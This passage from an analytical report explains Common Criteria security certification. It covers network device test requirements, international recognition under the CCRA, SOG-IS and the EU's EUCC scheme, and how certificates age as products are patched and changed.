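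Between versions, anyone who finds a requirement unclear or a test unworkable can ask for an interpretation. An interpretations team or the full community approves the answer and publishes it as a numbered technical decision. ND iTC's *Network Device Technical Decisions* lists 20 decisions published from April 2024 to March 2025, two of which apply only to the firewall module. Some are trivial, such as one about a missing section heading, but 12 of the 20 affect the document that contains the prescribed tests. *Clarification for FIA_X509_EXT.1 and FIA_X509_EXT.2* (2025), a 3 March decision on certificates, proposed a transition period that ended four weeks later.

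Two laboratories that use version 3.0e a few months apart may therefore have to run slightly different tests, and a buyer comparing the certificates would have to check which decisions applied to each. The difference is still much smaller than two laboratories could produce under EAL4, and anyone can look it up.

### What the fixed tests gain

The ND iTC says it wants evaluations to give "comparable, transparent and repeatable results". The profile largely achieves this for the functions it covers. According to Applus+ Laboratories, two products evaluated under the profile will both offer at least the mandatory security functions, examined to an equivalent depth.

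Prescribed tests also make it harder for a lenient laboratory to favor its customer. The laboratory cannot quietly leave out the unsigned-update test, because the certification body's reviewer knows that it belongs in the report. A second laboratory could also repeat the test and should get the same result, so random rechecks like those that exposed false pollution reports in Gujarat would be practical. Neither NIAP nor ND iTC requires such rechecks.

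Fixed tests still require some judgment. A vendor that sells twenty models of a switch will want the laboratory to test only one or two. The ND iTC allows this if the evaluator finds that the differences between models do not affect the required functions. If the vendor and the evaluator disagree, the certification body decides. The certification report must identify the tested models, but the reasons for choosing them can stay confidential.

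It is harder to tell whether the reform saved time. Vendors know the tests and can prepare for them, and NIAP limits how long an evaluation may run. But Cisco spent about ten months revising the security target for its Catalyst switches, and Alcatel-Lucent expected its EAL4 evaluation to take a year. These figures cover different products and measure time differently, so they show neither that the reform failed nor that it saved much time.

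### What they give up

The main loss is independent attack work. ND iTC has replaced much of the general method's vulnerability survey with four sources of suspected flaws:

| Type | Where the suspicion comes from | How much the laboratory decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight public sources of known vulnerabilities, and component makers' websites | Little |
| 2 | A list kept by the technical community | None |
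| 3 | The evaluator's own ideas from the manuals and the functional tests | Almost everything |
| 4 | Automated tools | The choice of tool |

This goes further than EAL1, which requires only a search for publicly known flaws. The ND iTC also expects evaluators to consider all remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in the whole device, including parts outside the security claim. A published flaw in a switch's web interface could therefore matter even if customers are required to keep that interface turned off. This reduces the danger of a narrow security claim, though mainly for flaws that somebody has already found.

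The method relies on types 3 and 4 to find new flaws, and the work on both can be superficial. Evaluators must use a port scanner, which shows which network services a device offers. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input to make it fail, is only recommended. Evaluators do not routinely see the source code. They can ask the vendor for more design information to settle a suspicion, but if the vendor objects, they need the certification body's approval. The public report states only that the evaluators considered flaws of types 3 and 4 and found none that a Basic attacker could exploit. It does not state how many they considered, so a buyer cannot tell how thorough they were.

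ND iTC concedes that vulnerability analysis is "inherently a subjective activity" and that its rules do not guarantee that different laboratories will find the same flaws. The rules are meant to set a minimum that certification bodies can check, and a laboratory under pressure to finish quickly has little reason to do more.

Letting vendors know the tests in advance is a fairly small problem. A vendor that knows about the three forged updates can pass by building a proper signature check, which is the purpose of the requirement. The risk is greater when a test has one known answer. For ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers, ND iTC publishes 20 test cases with the inputs and a fingerprint of each correct signature. A dishonest vendor could store the 20 answers, but evaluators must also give the device 15 random inputs and compare its output with that of a trusted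 implementation, so stored answers would not be enough.

Public tests encourage vendors to spend their security budget on the functions that laboratories examine. The effect is worst for functions that no profile covers. Virus scanning and intrusion detection are outside the network device profile. So is any router or firewall sold purely as an application, without its own operating system, although ND iTC expects to add such products eventually. Vendors of these excluded products need another profile, and if none exists they cannot get an American certificate. New kinds of product are the most likely to lack a profile, because a community first has to form and agree on requirements.

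In February 2025, NIAP updated its acceptance policy to stop vendors from leaving out important functions that profiles cover. An evaluation must now include a product's "core functionality", defined as the main purpose the vendor markets it for. In *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, atsec advises vendors to claim every relevant module and package as well as the base profile. For example, NIAP might ask why a product with wireless networking does not claim the wireless module. The policy will be hard to apply consistently to switches, because their main purpose is to carry traffic that the network device profile does not protect. Cisco's evaluation ended six months after the update with MACsec still outside the claim. Either NIAP did not consider this encryption core, or the evaluation had started too early for the new policy to matter.

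### Where Europe kept the deeper analysis

European certification bodies accepted prescribed tests. In Sweden, CSEC's *Scheme Note 23* (2017) set rules for reporting on them in evaluations under both NIAP's profiles and the collaborative ones. But the European bodies also kept certifying products by assurance level, and many customers still wanted a level. One vendor told atsec, in *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013), that it had taken a more difficult route to certification because its customers asked for a specific one. Vendors that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to meet both kinds of requirement, although the Common Criteria was supposed to end such duplication.

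The case for keeping assurance levels is strongest for smart cards and similar hardware. Their evaluators often work at AVA_VAN.5, the strictest level of vulnerability analysis. These evaluators also have a common minimum, set by shared catalogues of attacks, but they are expected to devise further variations for the specific chip they are testing. The smart card industry also introduced site certification, in which evaluators examine the policies and processes at a manufacturer's site. The 2011 industry draft recommended this as a model for checking the supply chains of other products.

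The deeper method suits a chip that protects bank cards or passports, since criminals can buy samples and attack them in private for months. Applying it to every office switch would be expensive, and NIAP's critics have not shown that the extra work at EAL4 found enough flaws in such products to justify the delay. NIAP's defenders also lack evidence that its fixed tests are sufficient, since a device that rejects three forged updates may still contain flaws that a moderately skilled attacker would find.

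Network device evaluators could borrow the catalogue of attacks without adopting the rest of the smart card method. ND iTC's list of type 2 flaws is meant to be such a catalogue. Evaluators who discover a new kind of flaw can propose it for the next version, and every laboratory would then have to look for it. However, more than ten years after the first release, the web edition of version 4.0 refers to an annex with this list but has no such annex.

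## How certificates are recognized across borders

Only some countries fully recognize a deep European evaluation of a smart card. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept one another's certificates up to a set depth of evaluation, and in 2014 they lowered that limit for most products. A smaller group of European countries kept a higher limit, and the European Union has since written its own rules into law.

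### What the governments promised

Government agencies from 13 countries, including the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, signed the version of the arrangement that took effect on 23 May 2000 (Common Criteria, 2000). They wanted customers in any of these countries to be able to buy a certified product "without the need for further evaluation".

The arrangement has no binding effect in national or international law, and the signatories agreed not to try to enforce it in court. They only "plan to recognise" one another's certificates. Members that disagree about a certificate are supposed to negotiate and then turn to the Management Committee, on which every member sits. If that fails, a member can stop recognizing the certificates in question. A member can also leave the arrangement by notifying the others in writing. Changing the text or admitting a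 new country requires a unanimous vote.

There are two exceptions. A member can decline a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national, international or European law. It can also decline one when it is considering the product for protecting classified information, but only for that use. A defence ministry could therefore insist on its own evaluation of an encryption device while the same country's hospitals relied on the foreign certificate. Members can also make separate agreements about sensitive government systems. The American government began evaluating products to protect classified data, so the arrangement leaves out much of the original market.

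These terms made the arrangement easy to sign, because a government that joins gives up very little. Under them, a member accepts only that another country's laboratory and certification body did their work "in a duly professional manner", using the agreed criteria and methods, and doesn't vouch for the product itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends buying certified products, but adds that a certificate is not an endorsement or warranty from Canada or any other organization that recognizes it.

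### How a country earns the right to issue certificates

Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them and need no laboratories or certification body of their own. To start issuing, a country has to convince all the existing members that its certification body is competent. The main test is a *shadow certification*, in which foreign experts observe the body as it supervises real evaluations.

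A European agreement that borrows much of the CCRA's wording, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), describes the procedure in detail:

1. The applicant nominates at least two products for evaluation at EAL3 or above, including at least one at EAL4.
2. The agreement's management committee selects two products and asks two or more experienced members to assess the applicant. They nominate a main team of two experts, and other members can send observers.
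3. The experts decide how much of the work they need to follow. They report within a month of finishing and recommend acceptance or rejection.
4. The committee aims to decide within two months. If it rejects the applicant, it should summarize its reasons and the main evidence.

After a certification body is admitted, other members should reassess it at least every five years. Under the SOG-IS agreement, the committee should give priority to reassessing any body it suspects of breaking the rules.

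This is more scrutiny than most governments accept from one another, but it has gaps. The CCRA calls the later assessments "voluntary". The assessors are also certifiers whom the others will assess in turn, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Observing two evaluations shows that a body can do careful work, but not that it does so when unobserved.

Running a scheme also takes people and money. Singapore left the CCRA in June 2015 because it could not give its programme the level of resources it considered satisfactory, according to the Common Criteria Portal. It returned a year later as an accepting member and began issuing certificates in 2019. New Zealand, which had shared a scheme with Australia, gave up its issuing status in October 2021 to reflect how much work it was doing. All ten countries that have joined for the first time since 2014 started as accepting members, and only Poland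 and Qatar have gone on to issue certificates.

### From EAL4 down to EAL2

Under the 2000 version, members recognized certificates up to EAL4, the lowest level at which evaluators see source code. In September 2012 the Management Committee announced plans to change the recognition rules. According to its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all the members supported collaborative protection profiles (cPPs), which vendors, laboratories and governments write together, but two unnamed members objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 for everything else. They evidently accepted the limit, since all 26 members ratified the new version on 8 September 2014.

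Under the current rules, a certificate based on a cPP is recognized at whatever level the cPP sets, up to EAL4. Any other certificate is recognized only up to EAL2, optionally with ALC_FLR, the requirements for fixing reported flaws. ANSSI's *International Agreements*, a page by the French cybersecurity agency, explains that a cPP also stops at EAL2 by default. It can go up to EAL4 only if its developers show that the work is objective enough for every CCRA scheme to carry out.

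A vendor can still get a certificate at EAL4 or EAL6, but the CCRA now covers only "assurance components up to and including the level EAL 2", according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. If a laboratory spent months reading a firewall's source code, the other members have not promised to recognize that part of the evaluation.

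The members gave themselves three years to adjust. Until September 2017 they went on recognizing recertifications and updates under the old rules.

### Why governments trusted one another less at greater depth

According to the official 2014 announcement, the members wanted to raise the security of ordinary products without delaying them or making them more expensive, and to reach results that were "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective".

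Gerald Krummeck, who ran a German evaluation laboratory, gave a blunter explanation in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012). He wrote that some nations had apparently concluded they could not trust other nations' certificates at the levels they had accepted before. He blamed the Management Committee for failing to set a common and sufficiently high standard.

His explanation fits how the levels work. A foreign government can guess fairly well what evaluators did at EAL1, but evaluators make many more choices at EAL4. According to the 2000 text, no criteria could cover every eventuality, and evaluators would need "expert professional judgement". The more an evaluation depends on judgment, the more the accepting government has to know about the evaluators. Knowing enough about them became harder as the membership doubled between 2000 and 2014.

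In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Krummeck's colleague Helmut Kurth pointed out that the CCRA had never specified the technical competence that certification bodies and laboratories needed, and that it lacked procedures for supervising them closely enough to make their results comparable. He thought the committee should fix these problems before it asked anyone to write cPPs. When he checked the official website in August 2013, none of the 119 protection profiles listed there was a cPP.

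Kurth also gave an example of how the search for comparable results could make evaluations less thorough. During the 18 months he spent helping to write a profile for operating systems, the group discussed whether evaluators of an open-source product could look at its source code, which anyone can download. One certification body at first said no, because this would "destroy comparability of evaluations". Laboratories that ignore the code will agree more often, but they could miss flaws that an attacker would find by reading it.

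Krummeck wanted laboratories to work more like doctors, with each one specializing and supervisors banning the charlatans. He accepted that two competent evaluators might reach different verdicts, as judges do, as long as each recorded reasons that someone else could check. A reader replied that Krummeck had ignored the reason for the change, which was that some evaluations took so long that the product was no longer on sale when they finished.

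Both men worked for a company that sells evaluations, and deep evaluations are worth more to such a company than short ones. But whatever their interests, they seem right to me that lowering the limit reduced the harm a weak certification body's certificates could do in other countries without making the body itself any stronger.

### The smaller European agreement

European governments instead demanded more proof of competence. Their group, SOG-IS, is named after the committee of senior officials that set it up. According to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, eleven countries began recognizing one another's ITSEC certificates in March 1998, and a new agreement extended this to the Common Criteria in 1999. The third version of the agreement, from January 2010, started with eight countries and was open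 only to members of the European Union and the European Free Trade Association.

SOG-IS members recognize certificates up to EAL4 for any product. They recognize higher levels only in a *technical domain*, a narrow class of products that they have agreed how to evaluate. The first domain was smart cards and similar devices. Several companies at different sites may have helped build such a device, so evaluators have to check more than the finished chip. A second domain covers larger hardware devices with a protective enclosure. Members recognize France's certificates up to EAL7 in both domains.

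A certification body has to qualify separately for each domain. It must have held ordinary EAL4 status for more than a year and issued at least three recognized certificates, and it then goes through another shadow certification. The committee can also send experts to inspect the body's laboratories and question their staff. It can select products and require an analysis of them using the group's shared list of attack methods. Kurth found that the CCRA lacked this kind of competence test.

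When the 2010 agreement began, only the French, German, British and Dutch bodies had qualified for smart cards. Spain had applied, and ANSSI's later list includes it. The committee could also accept a body only for certain levels or domains.

The members also excluded purely commercial certification bodies, arguing that the agreement required "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations". The CCRA of 2000 had accepted both governmental and private bodies.

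SOG-IS shows that governments will recognize deep evaluations if they can check one another's competence in a small field, but not that the method would work for 36 countries and every type of product. Each new domain needs its own attack methods, experts and inspections, and the group established only two domains in more than a decade.

### Who belongs and who does not

In August 2026, Common Criteria Portal listed 18 countries that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them.

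| Role | In Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and accept | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden | Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Malaysia, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Turkey, United States |
| Accept only | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Slovakia, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan |

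China and Russia are both outside the CCRA, and China's absence matters most. China has adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, but it certifies products through its own institutions. Since 2017, Chinese law has required critical network equipment and specialized security products to pass a Chinese certification or inspection before sale. A vendor with a CCRA certificate still needs Chinese approval for such products, and no CCRA member has promised to accept a Chinese certificate. Sharing a standard is therefore not enough for countries to recognize each other's certificates.

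The United Kingdom is on the list because it stopped issuing certificates in October 2019, although it had signed in 2000 and was one of the four countries first qualified for smart cards. Its National Cyber Security Centre cited weak demand and argued that good security also depends on how organizations design their systems, watch for threats and respond to them. It concluded that running a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources. The UK said it would keep helping to write collaborative Protection Profiles (cPPs) for technologies that interest it.

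Britain lost little by this decision, since its buyers can still rely on certificates that other governments pay to supervise. If many issuing members made the same choice, too few would be left to issue certificates. So far, new issuing members have replaced the ones that left.

### Whether alliances set the limits of trust

Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, argued that politics would limit the Common Criteria's ambition to become a global standard. He cited the growing militarization of cyberspace, a rigid framework, and rapid changes in technology. He thought governments trust certificates within their alliances, but that this trust may not survive a conflict between them. He also worried that nobody controls how a vendor manufactures a product after certification, and that the CCRA has no permanent staff to monitor compliance.

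The concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable because several certification bodies have close ties to intelligence agencies. The NSA manages the American scheme, and Canada's signatory in 2000 was its signals intelligence agency. Such an agency could find a flaw in a product, certify the product anyway and keep the flaw for its own use. Another government would struggle to detect this because the detailed evaluation report is confidential.

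The membership doesn't fit a simple version of Kallberg's argument. Only 19 of the 36 members belong to NATO. India and Pakistan are both members, as are Greece and Turkey. The United States recognizes certificates issued by India and Malaysia, although it has no defence treaty with either. SOG-IS membership doesn't match NATO's either, since Sweden and Finland belonged to SOG-IS long before they joined the alliance.

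But membership is weak evidence of trust because it commits a government to so little. A government can join and still refuse foreign certificates for classified systems, and it now promises to accept most evaluations only up to EAL2. A more modest version of the argument still holds: governments will accept shallow evaluations from almost any member, but deeper ones only from a smaller group that they can inspect. The absence of China and Russia is also consistent with Kallberg's view, though it isn't clear whether the members would have refused them or whether the two countries preferred to keep control of their own markets.

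The political boundary also restricts certifiers more than manufacturers. sec-certs lists a Norwegian EAL5 certificate, under both the CCRA and SOG-IS, for smart card chips from Datang Microelectronics, a Chinese company. Brightsight, a Dutch laboratory, evaluated the chips. A Chinese vendor can thus benefit from recognition by having its product tested and certified in a member country. Kallberg's concern about production matters most here, because the certificate covers the version the laboratory examined, and the other members have to rely on that evaluation for chips made later.

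### Europe turns recognition into law

The European Union has replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the EUCC. The European Commission created it through Implementing Regulation 2024/482 of 31 January 2024. EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, lists the regulation as in force. Every EU country has to recognize an EUCC certificate, even if its own agency does not trust the body that issued it.

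The regulation uses two assurance levels, which depend on the vulnerability analysis. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. This split is close to the CCRA's general limit of EAL2, which includes AVA_VAN.2. A product certified as "high" has therefore usually gone through analysis that countries outside Europe have not promised to recognize.

The EUCC also adopted the two technical domains from SOG-IS. According to the regulation's text, as reproduced by Lexaris, these are the domains widely used for AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, and a domain helps to harmonize evaluations.

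| Rules | Who can take part | Limit for most products | Deeper recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRA, 2000 | Any country, if all members agree | EAL4 | None |
| CCRA, 2014 | Any country, if all members agree | EAL2 | Up to EAL4 if a cPP provides for it |
| SOG-IS, 2010 | EU and EFTA countries | EAL4 | Up to EAL7 in two technical domains |
| EUCC | EU countries, by law | Usually AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, mainly in the same two domains |

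The EUCC began to apply in February 2025. National schemes had another year to finish evaluations already under way, and atsec reports that they could not issue new certificates from the start of March 2026. The EUCC is voluntary for vendors, though Applus+ Laboratories notes that other laws, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, may make it compulsory for some products. The European Commission has already amended the rules more than once. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) changed, among other things, the definitions and the provisions on certifying a series of related products.

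By mid-2026 France was issuing certificates under the new scheme. According to sec-certs, on 1 June it certified an application for electronic identity documents at EAL4 with additions, and the certificate is valid for five years. Its number ends in 49, which suggests that the French body had already issued dozens that year.

The EUCC also allows private companies to issue certificates, which SOG-IS did not. One such company, atsec, now has a certification body authorized to issue certificates up to AVA_VAN.4. That body has approved two of atsec's laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, and plans to work with both, so one company could evaluate a product and also certify the result. Accreditation rules require the two parts to act impartially, and the EUCC retains peer assessment for bodies that certify at the "high" level. But the main safeguard against lenient testing was the review of a laboratory's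 work by a separate government agency, and this arrangement weakens it.

Vendors worried that they would lose recognition elsewhere under a European scheme. Eurosmart (2023), a trade association for the digital security industry, called international recognition "a significant uncertainty" and asked EU countries to uphold the CCRA until the EUCC had an equivalent agreement with other countries. The Applus+ slides state that EU countries will end their participation in the CCRA, but France, Germany and the other European members were still listed as members in August 2026. The CCRA's management adopted a paper on co-existence in March 2025, and CSEC has written a Swedish procedure for applying it.

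The EUCC's legal basis may change again. In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law under which it created the scheme. The proposal also includes measures against high-risk technology suppliers from outside the EU, which would bring political trust directly into European law. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree to the proposal before it can take effect.

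Two countries can also agree directly to recognize each other's simpler tests. In 2022 France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI agreed to accept each other's certificates from fixed-time evaluations, which are cheaper than Common Criteria evaluations. The agencies know each other well and needed neither the CCRA nor a new European law to do this.

### What a buyer can still demand

Recognition saves vendors money. As atsec (2012) pointed out, a vendor with a widely recognized certificate can spread the cost of the evaluation over a large market. If only one government recognizes the certificate, that government ends up paying the whole cost.

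A government that recognizes a certificate has not promised to buy the product. Each government can still decide for itself which security functions it needs and whether a given profile meets those needs. For example, in early 2014 Australia, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom each published a statement on the proposed requirements for USB storage devices.

Suppose a Japanese laboratory evaluates a firewall at EAL4 against a security target that the vendor wrote. The United States would recognize the certificate only up to EAL2. An American agency buying for national security systems would still need a product that conforms to a NIAP-approved profile, so the vendor would probably have to pay for a second evaluation. The agency would also want proof that the firewall's cryptography had passed the American government's validation programmes. Keyfactor's *ISO/IEC 15408 (Common Criteria)*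 explains that under NIAP's rules a Common Criteria evaluation cannot replace this validation.

A vendor that used the network device cPP from the start would have a much easier time, because NIAP has endorsed it and the Japanese laboratory would have run the same tests as an American one. The vendor would still need the cryptographic validation. One evaluation can serve many markets, but mainly when their governments have agreed on the requirements before it begins.

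## How certificates age: cost, delay and patches

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, and the vendor has often replaced that version by the time the certificate arrives. CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 does not apply to version 1.0.1. How much this matters depends on how long an evaluation takes and how much it costs to repeat.

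### What an evaluation costs

The most detailed public figures on cost and duration are about twenty years old. American laboratories told NIAP that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides, repeats these numbers and attributes the cost to a small market, complicated work and the need for skilled staff. In the 1990s, some vendors reported spending $1 million or even $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4.

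The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, also collected data from laboratories for *Information Assurance* (2006). The scale on the report's chart of sample costs for EAL2 to EAL4 ends at $350,000, well below the top of the other range. Vendors negotiate prices privately with laboratories, so neither set of figures is a price list.

Vendors and laboratories also measure time differently. Laboratories count from signing the contract to the end of testing, while vendors count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it, which includes choosing a laboratory and writing the documents. Laboratory officials told GAO that the documents alone took about six months on average. An EAL2 evaluation that takes the laboratory four to six months can therefore take the vendor nearly a year. This fits a Cisco director's statement in FCW's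 *GAO* (2006) that 10 to 18 months was common, although six would be ideal.

Evaluations also had to wait for NIAP's reviewers. In February 2006, NIAP had 142 products in evaluation, equal to 20 to 28 months of arrivals at the rate of five to seven new products a month. NIAP had lost about ten reviewers in the previous fiscal year, and replacements typically needed 12 to 24 months of training.

Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten told GAO that the products on NIAP's list were not the latest versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed. The purchasing rule allowed agencies to postpone compliance, case by case, when no evaluated product used the latest technology.

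Vendors can save time and money by starting the evaluation before they release the product, as one vendor did. They can also keep their documents up to date, which makes the next evaluation faster and cheaper, and put the security functions into a few modules so that evaluators have less to examine.

Shapiro, who criticized the Windows 2000 certificate, told GCN (2007) that the scheme was sound and evaluation had some benefit, but that it was "not cost-effective". NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that evaluations found and fixed, so it could not refute him with numbers.

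Recent costs are harder to find than recent durations. Cisco spent ten months working on the security target for its Catalyst switches, which suggests that a year is still a realistic estimate of the whole process for a large vendor, even with fixed tests and a profile that supplies most of the text.

### The VAX security kernel

High-assurance products take the longest to build and evaluate, so they run the greatest risk of arriving after their market has changed. An early example is the VAX security kernel, which Digital Equipment cancelled in 1990. It was a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them isolated from each other. Digital wanted a production-quality system that could earn A1, the highest class in the Orange Book.

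The VAX processor was poorly suited to this. Some of its instructions revealed or changed sensitive information without first handing control to the monitor. The processor also had four privilege levels, called rings, and ordinary VAX operating systems used all four. The monitor needed one for itself, so the designers had to fit four virtual rings into the remaining three. They did this partly in software and partly in microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

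The engineering was good enough that Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko were still drawing lessons from it two decades later in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012), on subjects such as access control and keeping a secure system small. But commercial customers did not want mandatory controls. A faster evaluation would probably not have changed their minds, but it would have let Digital find this out sooner and at lower cost.

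### Windows 2000, from release to retirement

Windows 2000 had no shortage of customers, but its certificate matched the current software only briefly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | Microsoft releases Windows 2000 |
| August 2002 | Microsoft releases Service Pack 3, the version named in the certificate |
| October 2002 | Microsoft announces the EAL4 certificate |
| June 2003 | Microsoft releases Service Pack 4 |
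| July 2003 | Microsoft patches a flaw in a network service that is on by default |
| August 2003 | The Blaster worm spreads through that flaw |
| July 2010 | Microsoft stops supporting Windows 2000 |

Windows 2000 was 32 months old when it received its certificate. Eight months later, a new service pack replaced the evaluated one. Microsoft supported the product for more than ten years, so the certified service pack was the latest one for well under a tenth of that time. Even during those eight months, a careful administrator would have installed patches that the certificate didn't cover.

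In July 2003 that administrator could either keep the certified version, which had a published flaw that a worm was about to exploit, or install the patch and run software that no laboratory had evaluated in that form. Although an untested fix might introduce a new flaw, patching was clearly safer because attackers already knew about the old one.

The choice is harder for an organization whose rules require certified products. If an auditor reads the rule literally, the organization breaks it by installing an update, even when updating is sensible. The scheme is inconsistent on this point, since the network device profile assumes that devices will be updated, but those updates take a switch outside its certificate.

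The official list does not solve the problem, because a certificate can stay on it long after most customers have moved to a newer version. sec-certs records that an EAL2 certificate for a SecureWave product was valid from September 2006 to September 2012. A buyer who found it in its last year would have seen an evaluation of software at least five years old.

### Carrying a certificate over to a new version

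*Assurance continuity* is the recognition arrangement's main remedy. Its purpose is to avoid repeating work on the parts of a product that have not changed. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), by the development board behind the Common Criteria, describes the procedure:

1. The vendor lists every change since the certified version.
2. It works out which evidence each change affects, such as the security target, the design documents, the test records or the vulnerability analysis.
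3. It updates that evidence, tests the changed product and writes an *impact analysis report*.
4. The certification body that issued the original certificate decides whether the changes are minor or major.
5. If they are minor, the body adds the new version to the certificate's entry on its list and publishes a short report. This is called *maintenance*. If they are major, a laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, reusing earlier results where it can, and the body issues a new certificate.

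The board has since revised these rules. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) applies version 3.1 of the rules, from February 2024, in Sweden and still offers both maintenance and re-evaluation.

A change is minor if it has little or no effect on the assurance that the original evaluation provided. This does not depend on the size of the change, since rewriting one line can undermine the security of a whole product. A change to the functional requirements is normally major, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. Under the 2021 rules, a bug fix could be minor or major, because nobody can predict the extent of its effects.

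Under this test, the more closely a laboratory has studied a product, the sooner its evaluation goes out of date. At EAL1 the evaluators never see the source code, so a change to the code affects none of their evidence and counts as minor. At EAL4 the same change alters material that the evaluators relied on.

Maintenance is quick because it leaves most of the work to the vendor. A laboratory takes part only if the vendor has changed its development environment, for example by moving to a new site or version-tracking system, and it checks only that. The 2021 rules assume that the certification body has "an appropriate level of trust in the developer". They also generally limit maintenance to two years after certification, although a national scheme can lengthen or shorten the period.

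Maintenance has a more serious limit, which is that it considers only changes to the product. If researchers publish a new attack, a maintained certificate provides no assurance against it. For that, the vendor can ask for a *reassessment*, in which the original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. The laboratory looks for newly published weaknesses and rescores the old ones, since attacks that once needed an expert may have become easy. The outcome depends partly on whether the vendor publishes the report:

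| Result | Vendor publishes the report | Vendor keeps it private |
|---|---|---|
| Product still resists the attacker it claimed to resist | The certificate's validity is longer | No change |
| Product no longer does | Validity stays the same, but buyers can see the lower level it reaches | The certificate moves to the archive |

Reassessment is the right procedure for cases like the earlier example, where AI lowered an attack's score from 13 points to 9 while the product stayed the same. But under these rules the vendor decides whether to request it. A vendor that expects to pass can get a longer certificate, while one that expects to fail does better to let its certificate expire.

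### Flaw remediation and expiry dates

The ALC_FLR family of requirements covers how vendors fix reported flaws. At its first level, the vendor must have procedures for tracking flaws and telling customers about corrections. The second level adds a way for users to report flaws, and the third requires the vendor to send fixes promptly to registered users. Evaluators check these procedures but not the patches the vendor later produces. A customer can therefore expect a fix, but the certificate doesn't cover the patched product unless the vendor also goes through assurance continuity.

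Expiry dates limit how outdated a certificate can get. The usual five-year term suits a passport chip, which stays the same after manufacture, but it is far too long for network software that changes every few months. NIAP's two-year listings fit such software better, and its time limit on evaluations reduces the chance that a product is already old when it is listed. However, vendors must have their products re-evaluated more often. Cisco's August 2025 certificate should come up for renewal in August 2027, so if the next evaluation also takes most of a year, the company will have to start it in 2026.

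An expiry date still tells a buyer nothing about a flaw that someone publishes the week after certification.

### What European law requires after certification

The EUCC, the European Union's scheme, goes further by giving vendors legal duties for as long as the certificate lasts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which established the scheme, limits certificates to five years unless a national authority approves a longer period. It also requires vendors to ensure that products they sell as certified are "strictly identical" to the one that was certified. On its own, that rule would worsen the conflict between certification and patching, because a patched product is no longer identical to the certified one.

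Other provisions deal with flaws. As the European Commission (2025) sets out in the consolidated text, the vendor must publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. When it learns of a possible one, it has to record it and analyze its impact, using the attack potential score where that applies. The next step depends on the result:

- If the flaw probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate, the vendor sends a report to the certification body or the national authority "without undue delay".
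- If the attack is harder than the certificate's level covers, the flaw is residual. The product can keep its certificate, but the vendor must watch for changes in how customers use the product that would make the flaw exploitable.
- If the flaw is not residual and the vendor can fix it, the vendor proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If the flaw is not residual and the vendor cannot fix it, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

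A product certified at AVA_VAN.3 has to withstand any attack that scores 13 points or less. A newly discovered attack that scores 15 would be a residual vulnerability, but one that scores 12 would force the vendor to fix the product or lose the certificate.

The vendor makes the first calculation and has an obvious incentive to round up. The certification body can ask for all the relevant information, which discourages blatant cheating, but it first has to know there is something to ask about. The rules require the analysis within a period appropriate to how exploitable and critical the flaw is, but they don't specify a number of days.

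Smart cards need an additional rule, because a bank card may depend on a chip that another company has certified separately. If the chip's maker finds a possible flaw, it must inform the holders of certificates that depend on the chip. National authorities also tell one another and the EU's cybersecurity agency about flaws, but not how to exploit them, so that they can check whether other certified products have the same weakness.

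The certification body can suspend the certificate for up to a year in total while the vendor works on a fix. The vendor must then stop promoting the product as certified and tell its customers, so buyers get a warning that they cannot get from an ordinary expiry date.

### When the fix itself needs an evaluation

The 2021 international rules left open how to classify bug fixes. In December 2025 the European Commission amended the EUCC to define minor and major changes. A change is major if it *may* harm the assurance that the certificate expresses, and the listed examples include fixing an exploitable vulnerability. In Europe, such fixes should now go back to a laboratory, even though they are the patches customers need most urgently.

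This makes technical sense, because vendors write urgent fixes under pressure, in code that has already proved faulty, and such fixes sometimes fail or break something else. But a laboratory that needs even a few weeks to check a patch will finish long after attackers have worked out what it repairs.

One remedy in the scheme is *patch management*. The European Commission's annex on assurance continuity allows a certification to cover patches applied under a process that has itself passed assessment. The laboratory examines in advance how the vendor develops, checks and delivers patches, and the vendor can then use that process without treating every update as an unforeseen event. This is the most promising of the remedies because it allows for changes to the product, but it is optional and helps only if the vendor included it from the beginning.

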